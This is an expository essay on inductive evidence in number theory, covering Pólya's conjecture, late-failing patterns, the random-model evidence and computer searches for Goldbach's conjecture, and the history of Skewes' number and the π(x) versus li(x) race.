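Baker's view implies that the very first numbers matter more than their share of the sample would suggest. He doubts that the numbers from 11 to 1,000 would provide enough evidence without the ones before them. The first few numbers are not enough on their own either. For example, every odd number up to 10 is either prime or a square, but 15 is neither.

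Baker finds support in how mathematicians test conjectures. They start with the smallest numbers and work upwards, even when they could easily pick a thousand numbers at random below a million. This is weak evidence because, as he admits, small cases are also the easiest to compute. For some conjectures, mathematicians also have to calculate all the earlier cases before they can calculate the next one.

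### Pólya's conjecture

One of those conjectures is Pólya's own, published in 1919. He conjectured that, for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, while 1 has none, which counts as an even number.

| n | Prime factors | How many | Numbers so far with an even count | Numbers so far with an odd count |
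|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 × 2 × 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

According to Baker, Pólya noticed the pattern up to 100, checked up to 1,500 without finding an exception, and then published the conjecture. No one disproved it until 1958, when C. B. Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere below e⁸³², a number with 362 digits. Two years later R. S. Lehman found a specific counterexample, 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka proved that the smallest is 906,150,257. Pólya had checked about one in 600,000 of the numbers up to that point.

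Pólya's 1,500 cases gave him more reason to look for a proof than five would have, so they carried some weight, even though the counterexample seems to support what Baker wrote in 2007. With a prior of 1/2 and S(N) = 1/log₁₀ N, the 1,500 cases raise the conjecture's probability to 0.76. With the iterated logarithm of the previous section, they raise it to 0.60. Either figure would justify spending some time looking for a proof, but not confidence that one exists. A search that stopped just short of the counterexample would have raised the probability to 0.90 or 0.66, respectively. Treating each n as a fresh draw from Laplace's bag, with probability 1/2 set aside for "every ball is white", would have given 0.9993 after only 1,500 cases.

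The bag is a particularly bad model here because the cases are not independent. The gap between the two counts changes by one at each step. At n = 12 the odd count leads by two, so the conjecture cannot fail at 13 or 14. At a million the lead is 530, so the next 530 cases must pass.

Pólya's conjecture also had a rough argument in its favour. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors, namely one, and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so numbers with an odd count should outnumber the others by about the number of primes. The early cases are evidence against this argument. There are 25 primes up to 100, but numbers with an odd count lead by only 51 to 49, because 48 of the 74 composites have an even number of prime factors. Someone who looked at the size of the lead would have seen that the conjecture was holding only narrowly and that the argument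 for it was wrong.

Baker's later position is better, up to a point. The tiny numbers did test the conjecture hard, since the two counts are equal at 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, 40, 96 and 586, and then not again until 906,150,256. Baker holds that Pólya was justified in looking for a proof, and that a claim can have real support and still turn out to be false. This is a fair defence of Pólya. But Baker's reasons for valuing tiny numbers concern counterexamples that break a rule because of their own special properties, and 906,150,257 needs no special property to be a counterexample. It has an even number of prime factors, as about half of all numbers do, and it puts the even count ahead because the numbers before it had made the two counts equal. Even in the stretch where the conjecture first fails, the even count never leads by more than 829. Mathematicians had better grounds for doubt from theory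 than from the small cases, since the conjecture implies relations among the zeta zeros that they thought unlikely.

### Patterns that stop late

In 1988 the number theorist Richard Guy called the general danger the strong law of small numbers: "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Many sequences have to begin with the same few small numbers, so some will agree for a while by accident. For example, if straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside, they cut the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5, but into 31 for n = 6. The number of regions is the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that has n entries. Up to n = 5 this is the sum of the whole row, which is always a power of 2.

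Other patterns last longer because a formula is almost exact. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925..., so anyone who computed only twelve decimal places might conclude that it is a whole number. Gowers explains that it has a natural series expansion that begins 640,320³ + 744, after which all the terms are extremely small. The series comes from the j-function, whose coefficients McKay compared with the monster group. The third term is −196,884/e^(π√163), or about −7.5 × 10⁻¹³, which accounts for the gap. With 43 in place of 163, the gap is about 0.0002, so the nines end much sooner.

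David and Jonathan Borwein found a pattern in integrals that holds for seven cases and fails at the eighth. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the integrand by sin(x/3)/(x/3), then by sin(x/5)/(x/5), and so on through the odd numbers up to 13, leaves the integral at exactly π/2. Including the factor for 15 makes it smaller than π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The explanation starts with a plateau of height π/2 that runs from −1 to 1 and drops to zero at each end. The first integral is the height at the midpoint. The factor with x/3 replaces the height at every point by the average height within a distance of 1/3, which slopes the edges and leaves a flat top from −2/3 to 2/3. Each further factor shortens the flat top at each end, by 1/5, then 1/7, and so on. The midpoint keeps its height as long as these fractions add up to less than 1. The sum is 0.955 up to 1/13,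 and adding 1/15 brings it to 1.022. If the integrands are also multiplied by 2cos(x), the sum has to pass 2 instead of 1 before the pattern breaks. Because the sum grows only logarithmically, the pattern then holds for 56 integrals, and the next one first differs from π/2 in the 138th decimal place.

Gowers distinguishes a pattern that ends late, as with e^(π√163), from one that begins late. When he wrote, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits of π, which showed no sign of bias. If π were not a normal number, a bias would have to appear after those digits. He argues that such a bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. He finds the second claim slightly less convincing than the first because of examples like e^(π√163).

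The distinction depends partly on how one describes the pattern. In Pólya's conjecture, the odd lead ends where the even lead begins. A firmer difference between Gowers's two examples is that the late surprise in e^(π√163) comes from a term that anyone who knew the series could have calculated. Nobody knows of anything in π that could leave trillions of digits looking random and then make some digits more common than others.

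### Demanding cases and misleading ones

Small cases are a demanding test of a conjecture when larger numbers have more ways to satisfy it. Legendre's conjecture is that there is always a prime between N² and (N + 1)². There are two such primes for N = 1, five for N = 10 and 23 for N = 100, and the prime number theorem suggests that the number keeps growing roughly like N/log N. If the conjecture were false, it would most likely have failed for a small N. Paseau compares a conjecture of this kind that has passed its early cases to a climber who has got past the steepest part of the mountain. Baker had already accepted in 2007 that small cases are also a demanding test of Goldbach's conjecture.

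Checking small cases can even settle a conjecture when a proof covers all the large ones. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Paseau notes that one of the first estimates of "sufficiently large" was 3 raised to the power 3¹⁵, which has nearly seven million digits. By 2013 Harald Helfgott had lowered the bound to 10²⁷, and computers had checked every odd number from 7 up to that bound, which completed the proof.

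The early cases are misleading if larger numbers can violate the claim in more ways. Baker himself makes an exception for the claim that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. Larger numbers have more cubes below them, and the first counterexample is 87,539,319. He makes another exception for claims that have few instances among the tiny numbers. The only perfect numbers below 1,000 are 6, 28 and 496, and three cases are little evidence about whether every perfect number is even.

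Running totals such as Pólya's are unreliable evidence for a different reason. The odd count's lead tends to grow like √n, but the swings around that trend grow at the same rate, so the conjecture gets no safer as n increases. Checking more cases of it therefore doesn't give the reassurance that checking more cases of Legendre's conjecture would, since those would pass by ever wider margins.

The margin is therefore more informative than the number of cases passed, if one knows which quantity to measure. The first seven Borwein integrals all equal π/2 exactly, so their values give no sign that the pattern will fail. The pattern holds only while the sum of the fractions is at most 1. By the seventh integral the sum is already 0.955, and the next fraction, 1/15, takes it past 1.

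## Goldbach's conjecture and the random model of the primes

For Goldbach's conjecture, the margin is the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes. There are seven ways for 96, three for 98, six for 100, eight for 102 and 5,402 for 1,000,000. These counts are better evidence for the conjecture than the fact that none is zero, because a random model of the primes gives them almost exactly.

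### The search to 4 × 10¹⁸

*Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2014) describes a search, for each even number n, for the pair of primes that sums to n and includes the smallest possible prime. The program listed the primes in a block of 10¹² whole numbers by crossing out multiples of smaller primes. For each n, it then subtracted the small primes in order until the difference was also prime. This is usually quick, since about one in 21 odd numbers near 10¹⁸ is prime.

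According to the project's web page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, a block near 10¹⁸ took about 48 minutes on one processor core. The whole search used about 782 years of single-core time, spread over the idle hours of many computers. It reached 4 × 10¹⁸ on 4 April 2012, ten thousand times as far as Richstein (2000) had gone. Nobody has extended that limit much since. In 2025 a volunteer project that runs in web browsers added about 7 × 10¹³, or 0.002 per cent, but its developer conceded that the project could not rule out false reports from volunteers.

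A bug could in principle have hidden a counterexample. The team ran only about a seventh of the blocks twice, including all those below 4 × 10¹⁷, and kept counts of the primes in each block as a further check. Such bugs do occur. *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes a program that checks the conjecture up to 10¹³ in 54 minutes on one graphics card. The revised version corrects two faults in how the program's parallel parts worked together, withdraws some of the timings and repeats the check.

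The hardest even number in the 2012 search was 3,325,581,707,333,960,528. The smallest prime that leaves another prime when subtracted from it is 9,781, and all 1,205 smaller primes fail. Richstein had needed no prime above 5,569, so searching a range ten thousand times as long less than doubled the largest prime needed. For a number of this size to be a counterexample, every prime up to 1.7 billion billion would have to fail.

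### Building the model

Primes follow an exact rule, but mathematicians often calculate as if the primes were random. In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér used the simplest such model. About one in log t of the numbers near t is prime, so his model treats each t as prime with probability 1/log t, independently of the others. To estimate the number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes, one adds up, over all pairs t and n − t, the probability that both are prime. For n = 1,000,000 the total is 3,077, far below the true 5,402.

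Cramér's model ignores divisibility by small primes, so it treats even numbers as being as likely to be prime as odd ones, even though every prime except 2 is odd. We can correct for this by doubling the probability for odd numbers and setting it to zero for even numbers. This rules out half of the pairs that add up to a given even number, but makes each remaining pair four times as likely to consist of two primes, so the estimated number of prime pairs doubles.

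The correction for 3 lowers the estimate instead. Dividing n = 1,000,000 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so if t also leaves 1, then n − t is a multiple of 3. At least one of t and n − t is therefore a multiple of 3 unless t leaves 2, which happens for one t in three. For two independent numbers, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The correction factor is therefore 1/3 divided by 4/9, or 3/4.

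Since 5 divides 1,000,000, if t is not a multiple of 5, neither is n − t. The probability that neither is a multiple of 5 is therefore 4/5, instead of the 16/25 for two independent numbers, and the factor is 5/4. In general, a prime p contributes a factor of p/(p − 1) if it divides n and p(p − 2)/(p − 1)² if it does not.

| Correction for n = 1,000,000 | Factor | Expected number of ways |
|---|---|---|
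| none | – | 3,077 |
| divisor 2 | 2 | 6,154 |
| divisor 3 | 3/4 | 4,616 |
| divisor 5 | 5/4 | 5,770 |
| divisor 7 | 35/36 | 5,609 |
| all larger primes | 0.966 | 5,417 |
| actual count | – | 5,402 |

The final estimate is 0.3 per cent too high. For n = 100,000,000 the same calculation gives 291,579 ways and the true count is 291,400, so the error falls to 0.06 per cent.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already reached these factors in the early 1920s by a different route. Their formula for large n is

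number of ways ≈ 0.66016 × (product of (p − 1)/(p − 2) over the odd primes p dividing n) × n/(log n)²

The table replaces n/(log n)² with the integral of 1/(log t · log(n − t)), which is more accurate for numbers of this size. The product explains the unevenness among small numbers. It is 2 for 96 and 2.13 for 102, both multiples of 3, but only 1.2 for 98.

The project's page compares the refined formula with actual counts, treating 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as different. The formula is off by at most 40,150 up to 10¹⁰, and by at most 401,900 up to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²). Even numbers near the first limit have at least 27 million ordered pairs, so the error there is at most 0.15 per cent. Near the second limit they have at least 2 billion, so the error is at most 0.02 per cent.

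The model also accounts for the record prime 9,781. The even number that set this record has no small odd prime factor, so subtracting a prime from it has only about a 1 in 32 chance of leaving another prime. A run of 1,204 failures among the odd primes then has a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁶. That would be astonishing for a number picked in advance, but not in a search of 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers. Oliveira e Silva and his colleagues also counted how often each small prime was the smallest one that works, and found "excellent accord" with Hardy and Littlewood's predictions. The errors were about as large as a long run of independent random trials would give.

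### What the counts add to the checks

Baker held in 2007 that checking cases does little for mathematicians' confidence, so he had to explain their trust in Goldbach's conjecture another way. His answer, as Gowers summarises it, is that confidence rose greatly when tables appeared showing how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes, because that count rises on average as the even numbers get larger, which makes the small ones the hardest tests.

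Gowers accepts this but thinks it leaves out the best part of the evidence, which is that the counts match the random model. In his view, this match leaves "virtually no room for doubt", because the model is a more general claim than Goldbach's conjecture and so has more ways to fail, and because its predictions are precise and so easier to refute.

A rough calculation shows how much the formula's precision matters. Under a rival hypothesis, the number of ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. If the true count scatters around the formula's value as a random count would, with a typical error of about 74, then finding 5,402 ways multiplies the odds in favour of the formula over this rival by about 50. Knowing only that there is at least one way would leave the odds unchanged.

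Gowers's account is also safer than Baker's, because a rising count is reassuring only if the swings around it are small relative to the count, which they were not in Pólya's conjecture. For Goldbach's conjecture the swings are a tiny and shrinking share of the count, and a counterexample would need a swing of 100 per cent.

None of this rules out a formula that is accurate up to 10¹² and fails beyond it. To judge larger numbers, we have to consider what the model predicts for them and how far to trust it there.

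### A probability too small to believe

At n = 4 × 10¹⁸, where the search stopped, the formula gives at least about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to write n as a sum of two primes. It gives the lowest values for powers of 2, which have no odd prime factors to raise the product. If the pairs are independent and the expected number in which both numbers are prime is M, the chance that there are none is about e⁻ᴹ. Here that chance is e to the power −1.4 × 10¹⁵, a decimal with more than 600 trillion zeros before the first nonzero digit. Larger even numbers have still more ways, so the chance of a counterexample anywhere from this point on is less than 1,500 times this figure.

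The risk is much higher for small even numbers. For 98, the formula gives 3.7 ways to write the number as a sum of two primes, and so a 2.5 per cent chance that there are none. For 998, the chance falls to about one in a million. If Goldbach's conjecture could fail only by chance, the late-failure probability S(N) would be negligible by N = 10,000, and almost all of the 782 years of computing would have been unnecessary.

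A credence as extreme as the model's figure is unjustified, because the same calculation can give a badly wrong answer. Cramér's original model again gives about 3,077 ways to write the odd number 1,000,001 as a sum of two primes, and so a chance of around e⁻³⁰⁷⁷ that there are none. In fact there are none, because one of the two primes would have to be 2, and the other would then be 999,999, which is a multiple of 3.

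Tian and Yang (2026), in *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function*, give a general version of the problem. If a coin toss decides whether each whole number belongs to a set, then with probability 1 every number beyond some point is a sum of two members, since the chance that N is not such a sum is at most (3/4) raised to roughly the power N/2. The even numbers also make up half of all whole numbers, but no odd number is a sum of two of them, so a calculation based on density alone does not account for this kind of structure.

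The corrected model includes the effect of every prime divisor, but the primes could have some other structure that nobody has noticed. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that such a structure makes the model useless for very large n, and one chance in 100 that Goldbach's conjecture fails if so. Their credence that the conjecture is false should then be at least one in a million. Replacing the model's own estimate, e to the power −1.4 × 10¹⁵, with zero would not visibly change this figure, and neither would a longer search. The inputs are guesses, but any honest guesses would give a figure far larger than the model's estimate.

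Euler was less careful. He wrote back to Goldbach that he regarded the conjecture as "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it".

### Where random models have failed

How much to doubt the model depends partly on its record. In 1985 Helmut Maier surprised number theorists by showing that it fails for the number of primes in short intervals, such as those from x to x + (log x)³. At x = 10¹⁸ such an interval contains about 71,000 numbers, and about 1,700 of them should be prime. In Cramér's model, the ratio of the actual number to the expected number tends to 1 as x grows, with probability 1. Maier proved that the ratio does not tend to 1 for the real primes, because however large x gets, some of these intervals have too many primes by a fixed proportion and others have too few.

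The cause is again small divisors. If N is a positive multiple of 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the nine numbers from N + 2 to N + 10 are all divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. None of them can be prime, although Cramér's model gives them the same chance as their neighbours. Maier used the product of all the primes up to a bound that grows with x, and showed that for suitable interval lengths the imbalance does not disappear as x grows.

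In 1995 Andrew Granville revised the model by striking out the multiples of all primes up to roughly log x before drawing at random from the numbers that remain. This changes some predictions, including the size of the largest gaps between primes near x. Cramér expected them to be about (log x)², whereas Granville's version suggests at least 1.12 times that. William Banks, Kevin Ford and Terence Tao have since proposed another model, which strikes out, for each prime, the numbers that leave a randomly chosen remainder when divided by it.

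Maier's theorem is a good reason not to trust a model in cases where nobody has tested it, but it gives little reason to doubt Goldbach's conjecture. The number of ways to write an even number n as a sum of two primes depends on primes all the way up to n, not on one short interval. The predicted number is also very large. At 4 × 10¹⁸, the formula's prediction could be a trillion times too high and there would still be more than a thousand ways.

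Two of Hardy and Littlewood's conjectures also conflict because of small divisors. One is that a stretch of y consecutive numbers further along the number line never contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. This fits with the fact that primes become rarer as numbers grow, and with every count anyone has made.

The other conjecture is about patterns of primes. The numbers t, t + 2 and t + 4 are all prime only for 3, 5 and 7, because one of them is always a multiple of 3. No prime always divides one of t, t + 2 and t + 6, and these are all prime for 5, 7, 11 and again for 11, 13, 17. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that every pattern consists entirely of primes infinitely often, unless some prime always divides at least one of its numbers.

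In 1974 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true. They showed that some patterns that no prime rules out contain more numbers than there are primes in the initial stretch of the same length. Thomas Engelsma later found one with 447 numbers in a stretch of 3,159 consecutive integers, although there are only 446 primes up to 3,159.

Most number theorists believe the conjecture about patterns and expect the other to be false. If they are right, Engelsma's pattern should first consist entirely of primes somewhere between 10¹⁷⁴ and 10¹¹⁹⁸, which no search will reach. They therefore give more weight to a well-tested model than to an unbroken record of checked cases when the two conflict, but for Goldbach's conjecture the two agree.

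### How far the proofs reach

*An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026), a preprint from November, announces a proof, but no computer-checked version had appeared by early December. People regularly announce short proofs of this conjecture, and these have not survived scrutiny.

Pruss (2018), in *Provability and numerical experiments*, points out that the checked cases support the truth of the conjecture much better than its provability. Each even number checked has its own short proof, the pair of primes that sum to it. But even if every case has such a proof, a single proof that covers them all may not exist.

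Proven results limit how the conjecture could fail. According to SciLag's *Goldbach's conjecture*, Theodor Estermann showed in 1938 that almost all even numbers are sums of two primes. This means that the share of any exceptions among the even numbers up to X shrinks towards zero as X grows. János Pintz later proved that the number of exceptions up to X grows more slowly than X to the power 0.72.

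Hardy and Littlewood showed in the 1920s that the generalized Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent to about 1/2. The proof of November 2026 covers Dirichlet L-functions, the functions their argument needs, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Their bound therefore no longer depends on an assumption. It now rules out any structure that would make the conjecture fail for a fixed fraction of large numbers, but not one that would make it fail for only a few.

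Other results cover every sufficiently large even number but allow something slightly different from two primes. In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that every such number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Li and Liu's *Theorem (1+1.9) on the Goldbach Conjecture* (2026) adds the restriction that, when the second number is a product of two primes, the smaller is at most the larger to the power 0.9. *6 powers of 2 in the Linnik–Goldbach problem* (2026) proves that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes and at most six powers of 2. Even if someone proved such a result with two primes alone, the proof might cover only numbers far beyond 4 × 10¹⁸.

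For odd numbers as sums of three primes, theory and computation did together cover every case, which gave Helfgott's theorem. The search over even numbers helped with the computation. Olivier Ramaré and Yannick Saouter had proved that large numbers always have a prime fairly close below them, so subtracting a suitable prime from any odd number up to 8.37 × 10²⁶ leaves an even number within the checked range. *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875 . 10(30)* (2013) extended the check to almost 9,000 times the limit Helfgott needed.

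Goldbach's conjecture implies Helfgott's theorem, because subtracting 3 from an odd number greater than 5 leaves an even number, which can be split into two primes if the conjecture is true. By Pólya's rule, the theorem should raise confidence in the conjecture, but only slightly. There are far more ways to choose three primes than two, so the theorem would very probably have been true even if a few even numbers were exceptions to the conjecture.

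In September 2026, an AI system proved another consequence of the conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counted as in Pólya's conjecture. Mathematicians call this the Liouville form, after the function that is −1 for such numbers and +1 for the rest. Mangerel (2024), in *On Shusterman's Goldbach-type problem for sign patterns of the Liouville function*, had proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

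新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with a user called Captain Sude, proved Goldbach's conjecture for every even number above 2 without that assumption. According to the article, Astra handled the multiples of 4 on the first day and the remaining even numbers on the second, and the proof has passed Lean.

Half of the cases are immediate. If n/2 has an odd number of prime factors, then n = n/2 + n/2 will do. Otherwise suppose n/2 = pk, where p is a prime above 3, so that k has an odd number of prime factors. If 2p is a sum u + v of two numbers with an even number of prime factors, then n = ku + kv, and both terms have an odd number. (When n/2 has no prime factors except 2 and 3, one can multiply up from 8 = 3 + 5, 12 = 5 + 7 or 18 = 5 + 13.)

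The remaining step is to find u and v for every prime p above 3, such as 10 = 4 + 6 for p = 5. Astra argues by contradiction. If some p had no such pair, the values +1 and −1 would have to follow a strict multiplication rule on remainders after division by p, and every remainder that is a square would get +1. But for every p there is a prime whose remainder is a square, and primes have the value −1.

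Tian and Yang cite a 2026 preprint in which Meng, using AI tools, extends the result to odd numbers and to every combination of signs, with only seven exceptions, all 10 or less. Their own paper, prepared with help from GPT-6.1 Sol, does the same for a function that ignores repeated factors. For this function, all four combinations of signs occur for every N from 18 onwards. They prove this for N ≥ 100,000 by an argument that includes some finite checking, and test every smaller N separately.

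These theorems matter to number theorists partly because the sieve methods behind Chen's theorem cannot by themselves distinguish an odd number of prime factors from an even one. The theorems are weak evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, though. Half of all whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, but only about one in 43 is prime near 4 × 10¹⁸. The random model predicts about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to write an even number of that size in the Liouville form, over 300 times as many as it predicts for two primes. People who trusted the model already expected the theorem, and even those who doubted it for the primes could have expected the theorem because this set is so much denser.

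## Skewes' number and counterexamples beyond any search

Numerical evidence and theory both support Goldbach's conjecture. But in 1914, theory contradicted the numerical evidence for another claim about primes, that the logarithmic integral li(x) is always larger than π(x), the number of primes up to x.

The exact definition of li(x) is the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x. The integrand is infinite at t = 1, where log t is 0, so the definition leaves out the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and lets ε shrink to 0. The huge areas on the two sides have opposite signs and cancel. Gauss noticed that li(x) overestimates the number of primes up to x and checked this up to 3,000,000, according to Revers (2025), in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*. It is also an overestimate at the much larger values that have been checked since.

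| x | π(x) | li(x) − π(x) | Difference divided by √x/log x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 455,052,511 | 3,104 | 0.71 |
| 10¹³ | 346,065,536,839 | 108,971 | 1.03 |
| 10¹⁶ | 279,238,341,033,925 | 3,214,632 | 1.18 |
| 10¹⁹ | 234,057,667,276,344,607 | 99,877,775 | 1.38 |
| 10²² | 201,467,286,689,315,906,290 | 1,932,355,208 | 0.98 |

The counts come from Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races*, which starts the integral at 2, so its differences are smaller by about 1.

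A table of this kind leaves gaps in which the order might reverse. Büthe (2015), in *An analytic method for bounding ψ(x)*, closed these gaps up to 10¹⁹. He calculated the distribution of the primes from the zeta zeros up to height 10¹¹, rather than by listing the primes. He did this at closely spaced points and bounded how much the distribution could change between them. The calculation took only about 1,200 hours on one processor. Bailleul, Hayani and Untrau (March 2026), in *A Wasserstein metric approach to generalized Skewes' numbers. I. Prime number races*, still gave 10¹⁹ as the verified limit.

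### Littlewood's theorem

In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) and that the order then reverses infinitely often. Chao and Plymen, in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)*, call the numerical evidence against this at the time "overwhelming". Littlewood's proof gave neither an example nor an upper bound for where the first reversal occurs.

Littlewood's proof also showed how large the differences become. For some positive constant c, π(x) exceeds li(x) by more than c·√x·log log log x/log x at arbitrarily large x, and falls short by as much at other arbitrarily large x. Granville and Martin quote Dan Shanks's 1959 remark that the triple logarithm "goes to infinity with great dignity".

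### A constant and a sum of waves

The excess of li(x) over π(x) comes from the squares of primes. Riemann's method counts each prime as 1, the square of a prime as 1/2, the cube as 1/3 and so on, and li(x) is an unbiased estimate of the total. There are π(√x) squares of primes up to x, so they contribute ½π(√x), which is about √x/log x. Since π(x) counts only the primes themselves, it should be about √x/log x less than li(x).

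Granville and Martin also give the figures with ½li(√x) subtracted from the estimate. At the fifteen powers of ten from 10⁸ to 10²², the corrected estimate is too high four times and too low eleven times. This correction, which Riemann knew about in 1859, accounts for most of the steady excess in the original table.

What remains is the effect of the zeta zeros. Dividing by √x/log x gives

(π(x) − li(x)) / (√x/log x) ≈ −1 − 2·[sin(γ₁ log x)/γ₁ + sin(γ₂ log x)/γ₂ + …]

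where γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the heights of the zeros above the real line. The −1 is the effect of the squares. Each pair of zeros adds a wave in log x with amplitude 2/γ, which stays constant because the Riemann hypothesis is true.

For π(x) to overtake li(x), the waves must add up to more than 1. The waves from the first three zeros, at heights 14.135, 21.022 and 25.011, have amplitudes of 0.141, 0.095 and 0.080. Even if they peaked together, they would cancel less than a third of the constant. The first twenty amplitudes add up to 0.98 and the twenty-first brings the total to 1.01, so a reversal needs at least 21 waves near their peaks at the same x. In practice it needs many more, because the waves never line up perfectly.

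The waves are also slow. The first and slowest repeats each time log x grows by 2π/14.135, or 0.44, which is a 56 per cent increase in x. It goes through only 97 cycles between 2 and 10¹⁹. Büthe's check covered ten billion billion whole numbers, but that range included fewer than a hundred places where this wave could peak along with the others.

The last two columns of the table show why the raw margin is misleading here. The difference grows from about three thousand to almost two billion, but the scaled difference fluctuates around 1. As in Pólya's conjecture, the bias and the fluctuations grow at the same rate, here like √x/log x. *Chebyshev's Bias* gives the scaled difference a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.21. A reversal therefore requires a value nearly five standard deviations below the mean, whether x is 10¹⁰ or 10²².

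The waves can together reach any height eventually, because their amplitudes have an infinite sum, but it is difficult to prove that enough of them line up. A theorem of Dirichlet guarantees that any n waves will all be close to the start of a cycle at some arbitrarily large x, and near such a point they rise together. The range of log x that may have to be searched grows exponentially with n. Lining up n waves therefore requires log log x to be roughly n, and those waves add an amount roughly proportional to log n, which produces the triple logarithm. Littlewood's theorem is easier to prove if the Riemann hypothesis is false, because a single outsized wave is then enough to reverse the order.

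### Bringing the bound down

In 1933, Stanley Skewes, a student of Littlewood's, found the first upper bound for the first reversal, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) gives the bound as e^(e^(e⁷⁹)), or about 10^(10^(10³⁴)). In 1955 he proved a much larger bound without the assumption. People use "Skewes' number" for either bound and for the first reversal itself.

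| Year | Found by | A reversal occurs | Zeta zeros used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Skewes | below 10^(10^(10³⁴)), given the Riemann hypothesis | – |
| 1955 | Skewes | below 10^(10^(10⁹⁶⁴)) | – |
| 1966 | Lehman | near 1.59 × 10¹¹⁶⁵ | 12,500 |
| 1987 | te Riele | near 6.66 × 10³⁷⁰ | 50,000 |
| 2000 | Bays and Hudson | near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶ | 1 million |
| 2015 | Saouter, Trudgian and Demichel | near 1.397 × 10³¹⁶ | 525 million |

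R. S. Lehman made the great advance by taking a weighted average of π(x) − li(x) over a narrow interval of log x, with weights following a bell curve, instead of evaluating the difference at a single x. Averaging flattens fast waves but hardly affects slow ones. With Lehman's settings, the wave of the 12,500th zero keeps less than a thousandth of its amplitude, so he could add up the earlier waves on a computer and bound the effect of all the rest. If the average is positive, the difference must be positive somewhere in the interval. This method doesn't require finding any primes near 10¹¹⁶⁵. *The Skewes number for twin primes* (2011) reports Lehman's finding that π(x) exceeds li(x) there for more than 10⁵⁰⁰ successive integers.

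These proofs can succeed by a narrow margin. When Revers recalculated the interval that Chao and Plymen had used, near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶, two million waves added up to 1.00655. This exceeds the constant 1 by 0.00655, and the possible errors total at most 0.00616, so the calculation still proves that π(x) exceeds li(x) for more than 4.6 × 10¹⁵⁴ successive integers.

None of these bounds after 1933 assumed the full Riemann hypothesis. Lehman needed it only up to a height that computers had already checked, and one of his error terms covered any higher zeros that might lie off the line. The proof of November 2026 made that term unnecessary. The term had also stopped Revers from narrowing his intervals further, so others should now be able to locate the reversals more precisely.

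Nobody has proved that the reversal near 10³¹⁶ is the first. Revers looked for earlier candidates by summing the oscillating terms from a million zeta zeros. The sum reaches 0.934 near 10⁴¹·⁶⁵ and 0.969 near 10¹⁹⁰·¹³, which is closer to a reversal than anywhere else he lists below 10³¹⁶. He warns that his plots sample only some of the points, so the true peaks could be higher. Bailleul and colleagues say that most people expect the first reversal to be close to the known one. Direct calculation will not settle the matter, because the work in Büthe's method grows like √x and reaching 10³¹⁶ would take something like 10¹⁵⁸ steps.

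This history also explains why Baker had to give up his 2007 example of a claim that might hold for every "minute" number and fail later. He chose li(x) > π(x), supposing that the Riemann hypothesis was false, and relied on Skewes' 1955 bound, which is so large that writing it takes exponents on exponents. Baker now accepts D'Alessandro's objection, which cites a bound from 2010, but Lehman's 1966 bound had already placed the first reversal among the minute numbers. The size of the 1955 bound showed only that Skewes could not rule out a large first reversal. Baker's wider worry still holds in a weaker form, because a number with 317 digits is easy to write down but far beyond the reach of any search.

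### How often the order reverses

In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how rare the reversals are. In such races, the ordinary percentage of numbers up to X need not approach a limit as X grows, so they weighted each x by 1/x, which makes the range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ count as much as the range from 10¹¹ to 10¹². By this measure, the share of numbers x for which π(x) exceeds li(x) is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one part in four million.

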